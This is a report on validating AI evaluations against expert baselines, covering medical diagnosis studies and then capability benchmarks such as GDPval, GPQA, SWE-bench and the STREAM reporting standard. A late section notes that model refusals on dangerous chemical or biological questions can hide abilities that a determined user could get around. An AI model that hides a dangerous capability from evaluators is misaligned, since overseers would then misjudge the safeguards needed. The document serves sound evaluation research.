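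Researchers rely heavily on professional judgement as a reference standard. Of 142 studies in *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, 56% had medical professionals rate the answers and 37% used exam questions. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to sort 789 treatment-related studies by type of ground truth. It classified 399 under human opinion, 47 under observed patient outcomes and 4 under randomised outcomes. The model used only titles and abstracts, so the counts are approximate, but the gap between human opinion and patient outcomes is too large to be a sorting error.

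Kaul and Khurshid argue that scoring AI against human opinion makes it hard to recognise a system that is better than any expert. They also checked the scoring criteria of HealthBench Professional against clinical guidelines. Of 985 criteria about medicine, 881 (89%) had direct support in a guideline and 28 contradicted one. This suggests that the criteria mostly reflect agreed practice rather than one doctor's preferences, but a model that gave better advice than the guidelines would lose points for it.

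### What health benchmarks contain

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined the questions themselves, using GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks, including HealthBench. Two physicians found the model's labels reasonable in 97% of a sample.

| | Share of benchmark queries | Share of US office visits |
|---|---|---|
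| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Only 5.2% of the queries included laboratory results and 0.6% included text copied from a medical record, although patients increasingly bring both to chatbots. Fewer than 0.7% concerned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Only 9 of the 73 queries about suicidal thoughts came from the newer benchmarks of conversations and wearable data, so the kind of failure that Mount Sinai found in ChatGPT Health's crisis banner is almost untested.

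The comparison with office visits is imperfect, because people may ask a chatbot different things from what they ask a doctor. The reported share of queries about people over 65, 4.6%, is probably too low, because the researchers counted only queries with some clue to the person's age. They claim only that the benchmarks provide little evidence about whether models do worse on the missing topics. They recommend that developers publish a profile of the queries in each benchmark, much as researchers report who took part in a clinical trial.

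### Right diagnosis, wrong list

Rao and colleagues seem to have found a striking weakness in how models reason. Mass General Brigham announced that all 21 models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information. The models often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions, but Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reported that every model failed more than 80% of them.

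The size of this contrast depends on the scoring, which gave no credit for a partly correct list. Suppose that a question offers 12 possible diagnoses, and that a model judges each one correctly 87% of the time, with independent errors. Its chance of getting all 12 right is

0.87¹² ≈ 0.19

so it would fail 81% of such questions. A final diagnosis is normally a single disease, so errors have far less chance to accumulate. The study's accuracy measure, which seems to give partial credit, puts the gap at about 21 points (13 above the baseline type of question for the final diagnosis and 8 below it for the differential). On failure rates, the gap is about 70 points.

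The models still did worse on the differential, but by a smaller margin. Some of the gap must come from the order of the questions, because the final diagnosis comes after the test results. Rao and colleagues also contrast the models with clinicians, who they say keep several possibilities open. But no clinician answered the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not design the study to compare models with people. Doctors might also fail most of these questions under an all-or-nothing rule.

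Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary score, PrIME-LLM, which they say separates models better than plain accuracy does. They plot a model's accuracy on five types of question as the corners of a pentagon and divide its area by that of a perfect pentagon. With accuracies *a₁* to *a₅* in order around the pentagon, this works out as

(*a₁a₂* + *a₂a₃* + *a₃a₄* + *a₄a₅* + *a₅a₁*) / 5

If a model has the same accuracy on all five question types, its score is that accuracy squared. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, or 0.66 to 0.81 when squared, and the reported scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. Most of the wider spread in scores therefore comes from squaring, and the two measures rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98). The score also depends on which question types are adjacent on the pentagon, and that order is arbitrary.

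Only one medical student marked each response. Susana Manso García, a family doctor who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), said that this adds some subjectivity and that the cases, which are public, may have been in the models' training data. She still considered the study robust.

### What the reporting and bias tools require

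Researchers have written checklists for reporting studies like these, and *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* notes that many journals now require one. Reviewers use QUADAS-2, by contrast, to judge whether a study's design could have biased its results.

| Tool | Used for | Requirement for the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Reporting the diagnostic accuracy of AI | Describe it well enough for others to repeat it, justify the choice, and state whether the people who set it knew the AI's results |
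| TRIPOD-LLM | Reporting studies of language models in healthcare | Describe who labelled the data, what instructions they had and how well they agreed |
| CHART | Reporting studies of chatbots that give health advice | Define a successful answer and describe how evaluators judged it |
| QUADAS-2 | Judging bias in diagnostic accuracy studies | Judge whether it is likely to be correct, whether the people who set it knew the test's results, and whether every patient had the same one |

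The ChatGPT Health study would do well on the reporting requirements because it justifies every vignette's label, including the questionable one for the asthma case. A paper can therefore meet these requirements even if its reference standard is doubtful. HealthBench would only partly satisfy TRIPOD-LLM, because OpenAI measured agreement between doctors only on the consensus items. The Johannesburg study describes its first panels well but does not make clear whether the senior panels knew which diagnoses came from the models.

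The QUADAS-2 question about blinding divides the cases more sharply. Microsoft's CPCs and Google's scripted scenarios pass because the diagnosis existed before any AI was given the case. The first Johannesburg panels also pass because they settled on a diagnosis before reading anyone else's. The senior panels fail because they saw the models' diagnoses, and the Los Angeles reviewers fail because they read the AI's recommendation before deciding what was best. AMIE's trial with real patients in Boston fails because the doctors had AMIE's suggestions before they wrote the diagnoses that served as the standard.

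Microsoft's test has trouble with another part of QUADAS-2, which covers whether the person interpreting the test knew the right answer. The problem is that the Gatekeeper had the diagnosis when it invented results for the AI and the doctors to interpret.

QUADAS-2 was designed to assess one test at a time, so it has no questions about comparators. An extension, QUADAS-C, asks reviewers whether the same patients had both tests or were randomly assigned to one, and whether the people interpreting each test did so without knowing the result of the other. The Boston emergency experiment meets both conditions. In the Los Angeles study, the same patients had both tests, but the treating doctors may have read the AI's advice.

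Neither tool suits exam-style tests of language models without changes. The review *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* added questions to QUADAS-2, such as whether a study had fixed its prompts, model versions and rules for partial credit in advance. The question about partial credit would be valuable for diagnostic studies, where choosing between top-1 and top-10 accuracy can change a score by 30 points.

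They also asked whether raters were unaware of the correct answers while scoring. That can work for multiple-choice questions, where a rater can record the chosen option before checking the key, but a doctor cannot grade a list of diagnoses without knowing the right one. For free-text answers, hiding who wrote them matters more. Researchers often skip this step. In the infectious disease review, 24 of the 31 studies had no blinding, and in the tumour board review only 8 of 31 blinded their assessors.

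## Lessons for capability evaluations that use expert baselines

Developers and outside evaluators also compare AI models with experts in other fields, such as virology, programming and office work, and use the results in safety decisions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It says that people often treat expert-level performance as the threshold for high competence, and that some companies' risk categories depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both regard a model that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher as high-risk.

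Companies also use expert comparisons to make claims about work. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Tejal Patwardhan describes the company's test of professional tasks as "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people.)

Errors in these comparisons can make a model look more or less capable than it is. If the experts had too little time or poor tools, the model looks better than it is, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that its risks may then be overstated. If the answer key is wrong, a capable model loses points for right answers, and a company may underestimate the safeguards needed.

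### Three tests and their experts

Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Test-takers have to select every true statement in a list and no false ones, a rule much like the all-or-nothing one that Rao and colleagues used. A low human score therefore does not mean that the virologists know little.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test's human baseline comes from experts who each answered a subset of the questions matched to their expertise. Suppose three virologists each score 50% on their own third of a test and would score 20% on the other two-thirds. The matched baseline is 50%, but each of them would score only 30% on the whole test. A model that scores 40% is below the baseline but ahead of every individual virologist. Whether to call it "expert level" depends on whether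 the question is about replacing one specialist or a team.

Shortening the test makes the comparison with virologists harder to interpret. Of the test's 279 questions, 172 need images, so the Beam developers ran only the other 107 and limited their claims to those. If the virologists found the image questions harder or easier than the rest, their average over both kinds should not be compared with a text-only score.

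*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, scores models by expert comparison rather than against an answer key. Experts in 44 occupations, with at least four years' experience and an average of 14, turned work from their own jobs into tasks, each with a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts in the same occupation then compared that product with a model's without being told which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time on 220 tasks. Later results put the top model at about 74%.

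When ties count in the model's favour, 50% is too low a threshold for parity, because two equally good workers who tied on a tenth of tasks would each win or tie 55% of the time. The graders also agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. Assuming they would agree 50% of the time by guessing, their kappa is 0.42, close to the kappa for the doctors who graded HealthBench.

The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Appearance probably affected the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks and 46% on PDFs. Different occupations produce different kinds of file, so formatting may explain only part of this gap. But Patwardhan and colleagues also found that Claude did especially well on layout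 and GPT-5 on accuracy. A single win rate combines the two, although an accountant's client would care much more about accuracy.

Researchers who can't afford expert graders use automated judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) had three inexpensive models judge GDPval comparisons, and the models agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time. The model used for the main analysis matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. With so small a sample, its true rate of agreement with experts could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

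GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) used experts to check its answer key. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist wrote each question, and two others in the same field tried to answer it. If they chose the writer's answer, or recognised their own mistake after reading the explanation, Rein and colleagues took this as evidence that the question had an objective answer. They also had skilled people from other fields try the questions with web access, to identify the ones a search would not solve. Experts in the field got about 65% right, or 74% not counting mistakes they recognised themselves.

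The best-known version, GPQA Diamond, keeps the 198 questions that had the strongest expert agreement and that most of the outsiders got wrong. The same experts' scores on Diamond aren't a fair baseline, because the researchers chose the questions partly by whether those experts got them right. Selecting by agreement also removes questions that the writer got right and the other experts got wrong, which are the most likely to show that a model outperforms a typical expert. The best models now answer more than 90% of the Diamond questions correctly, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists Diamond as a legacy test.

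### What wrong answer keys do

MedCalc-Bench asks a model to read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as one for stroke risk. To produce the answer key, its creators had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts from each note and used scripts to combine them. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 27% of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein. In another, the question called for a high blood sugar correction for a patient whose blood sugar was low.

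Ye and colleagues checked the answers by having five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each one without seeing the original. They generally kept a new answer if at least four copies agreed, which gave them new answers for 887 of the 1,047 in the test set. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the copies agreed that the notes did not allow a calculation. Some of the 220 differences may be minor, since a one-point difference on a short scale exceeds 5%. Under the paper's methods, the same difference counts as agreement when answers are compared with doctors'.

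Three doctors on the research team then worked out 50 of the most disputed scores, mostly without seeing either answer. Their results matched the new answers in 37 cases and the original ones in 10. The researchers had chosen cases where the two sets of answers differed most, so the 20% match with the original answers doesn't measure their overall accuracy. Only one doctor scored each case, and that doctor could have made a mistake.

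The correction raised the scores of four leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Against the original answers, they had scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 questions. If all the new answers are right, only 601 of the original answers were correct, so a perfect model would have scored about 68%. The four models were therefore close to a perfect model's score, and one was slightly above it. That model must have repeated some of the original mistakes, or some of the new answers must be wrong. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because most of the new answers come from Gemini, and other language models may share its errors.

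Wrong answers in a benchmark also affect training, because developers reuse benchmark questions to teach models. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 questions that doctors had answered, the first copy averaged 38.4% late in training and the second averaged 51.9%.

People write software tests, often for another purpose, so the tests can be flawed even though they seem more objective than an expert's opinion. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix a problem in a real program, and the fix is checked with tests from the original project. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company stopped using it because some tests were flawed and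 some solutions had leaked into training data. Many of the audited tests rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring details that the task did not mention.

Tests that reject correct work make a model look weaker than it is, while memorizing the original fix makes it look stronger, so the score alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, but the figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. Like the 52% from the ChatGPT Health study, the figure has been repeated without its denominator.

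OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. The company warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured one cause of these failures. Some tests rely on a name or file path that the task never states and a model could not have inferred, such as what the original programmer called a constant. Of 98 graded stages in one benchmark, 25 had such a test. The affected parts failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts. Removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of the models but shifted their scores. Safety thresholds usually depend on the score, so a benchmark that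 is good enough for ranking models can still give the wrong answer about risk.

Across four other benchmarks, Ding found the problem in a third or more of tasks whose descriptions came from release notes or AI summaries, but in almost none of those that someone had screened or written to fit the tests. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, including audit results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset.

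### Guidance on human baselines

The standard from McCaslin and colleagues, which draws on a 2025 paper about human baselines by Kevin Wei and others, sets out what a developer should report about the people in a comparison. The basic items are the number of participants, their qualifications, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, the report must also describe how the researchers recruited and motivated the participants, how long a typical question took, and how certain the human score is. It should disclose any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. In justifying these items, McCaslin and colleagues add that researchers should ideally calculate the sample size in advance, since small groups of experts give unreliable baselines.

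"Expert" needs a definition because the word covers so many kinds of people. Buckley and colleagues ask whether the baseline in medicine should be average or outstanding doctors, and generalists or subspecialists. For some purposes, the baseline should be non-experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, tested under the same conditions as the AI. Such a sample can show how a model compares with people in general, but a model could beat most of them at virology and still lack the knowledge to help a laboratory.

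Several tests from 2026 show how researchers apply this advice. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests biological tasks that involve programming, required participants to have a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning, and two years of Python. The researchers checked résumés and used screenshots to confirm that nobody had used AI. Participants had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. Someone who used all five hours earned $40 an hour, which is modest for this level of training, and a flat fee rewards finishing quickly. In the invented model report that McCaslin and colleagues use as an example, participants earn $200 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores.

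*TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing AI experiments, did more to help its 24 experts perform well. It matched them to tasks in their own research areas and paid them for 4 to 16 hours of reading beforehand. They worked with the same time limit, computing budget and coding assistant as the AI. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, so the baseline is higher than typical expert performance. If attempts at a task vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two will score 5 to 6 points above the mean, on average. A report that uses the best attempt should therefore give the average as well.

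Having experts attempt the tasks before anyone tests a model can also reveal faults in the tasks and in their time estimates. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of professional tasks, experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. About 10% had a minor fault, which the researchers fixed and then looked for in the other tasks. The task writers had estimated 1.70 hours for the sampled tasks, 24% more than the 1.37 hours the experts took. The paper reports an overestimate of 33% because it compares the actual time for the sample with the estimate for the whole benchmark (1.82 hours). Overestimates matter if a developer uses them to claim how much working time a model saves.

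### Rules from the medical studies

The medical cases suggest some more specific rules.

- Let experts use their normal tools. Denying doctors reference works cost them about 14 points in Microsoft's study. If the answers are online, write new tasks instead of cutting off the internet. Whether to allow AI depends on the decision. To find out how much risk a new model adds, compare it with people who already have the older models.
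- Report the number of independent tasks, and calculate the uncertainty from them. Even the example in the STREAM standard has this problem. It gives a score of 47.3%, a standard deviation of 8.2 points over 10 runs and an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Variation between runs alone produces almost exactly that interval (1.96 × 8.2 / √10 is 5.1 points), so it does not show how the score would change with different questions. GDPval has nine gradings per task for each model, but only five tasks per occupation, too few to support a claim about accountants or nurses.
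- Settle disagreements blind, as the Johannesburg study apparently did not. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases where the model and the key agree, since both may be wrong.
- Show how much the result depends on the most doubtful answers. One disputed asthma scenario supplied most of the failures behind the headline about ChatGPT Health. A developer can recalculate the score without the contested questions and publish both figures.
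- Keep the people who wrote the key out of the baseline. They may remember the answers. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting scientific results, recruited a separate group of experts and matched them to questions in their fields.
- Give both sides' answers to the same graders, mixed together, unlike in the Grey Matters comparison. If the graders use a rubric, it should deduct points for bad suggestions.

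### Where medicine is a poor guide

Some of these lessons do not carry over directly to tests of dangerous capabilities. In medicine, overrating the AI is usually the more dangerous mistake, because a hospital might rely on it too much. A flawed answer key that lowers the AI's score can therefore seem cautious in medicine, but in a safety test it could hide a dangerous ability.

Safety tests should also summarize results differently from clinical studies. Patients need a system that is reliable on average, while a person trying to misuse a model can ask many times and keep the best answer. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a model's maximum score as well as its mean. Giving the AI several attempts and doctors only one would be unfair in a clinical comparison, but it may be realistic to allow a model several attempts in a safety test.

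Models may also refuse to answer dangerous questions, which is rarely a problem when comparing them with clinicians on ordinary diagnosis. *ABC-Bench* corrects its scores for refusals and marks results as low-confidence when a model refused on at least half of the attempts. Otherwise, a low score might reflect safeguards that a determined user could get around.

Medical researchers can sample real patients and sometimes wait to see what happens to them. Evaluators of AI misuse have no equivalent list of attempts from which to draw a representative sample, and they can't let a harmful project run its course to check a prediction. Even GDPval, which tests ordinary work, gives the model all the information it needs at the start, as a written clinical case does. GDPval found that performance fell when the model was given less context.

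Expert baselines also inform some thresholds that are about how much a model helps novices. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are concerned about models that help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. Beating experts on a written test is indirect evidence that a model would help novices in this way, since members of the public in the Oxford trial often failed to get help from models that could produce the right answer. McCaslin and colleagues describe human uplift studies, which measure how access to a model changes people's performance, as a separate kind of evaluation.

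### When models know more than the experts

A panel of experts can't reliably grade answers that are better than its own. Evaluators can still measure progress in a few ways, but each has a drawback.

Evaluators can choose tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as a program that must run correctly. Graders then don't need to be better than the model to see that it is right, although the coding benchmarks show that the tests can be wrong. This approach also concentrates measurement in a few fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. It points out that automatic checking also makes it easier to train models in these fields, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

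Researchers can also use outcomes as the reference standard. *SciPredict* scores models' predictions against the results of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics, so a model that disagrees with every expert is still marked correct if the experiment supports its answer. However, a single experiment can be misleading, and a model may have had access to the published result.

When human judgement is the only way to grade answers, giving the panel more time, better evidence and the arguments for each answer may help. GPQA's experts could often recognise a mistake after reading an explanation, even though they had not found the answer themselves. But an explanation can persuade people of something false, as misleading citations did in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. To measure this weakness, researchers can include some questions with known answers and give the panel persuasive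 arguments for a wrong answer.

Another option is to replace the human baseline with a stronger model, as Patwardhan and colleagues suggest for GDPval. The test then has no upper limit, because a new model can always win more often than the last. But McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks only slightly better than the one before while the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous. They suggest asking experts to agree on which scores would be concerning, ideally through a structured method such as a Delphi process, in which a panel revises its estimates over several rounds. The experts must judge what a score would mean in practice, but they don't have to outperform the model.

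Human baselines will remain useful for longer on tasks that take people days or weeks, but baselines for such tasks are expensive. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original measure of AI's abilities took human contractors eight hours or less, so the organisation needs longer ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work and probably cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks and checking the answers.
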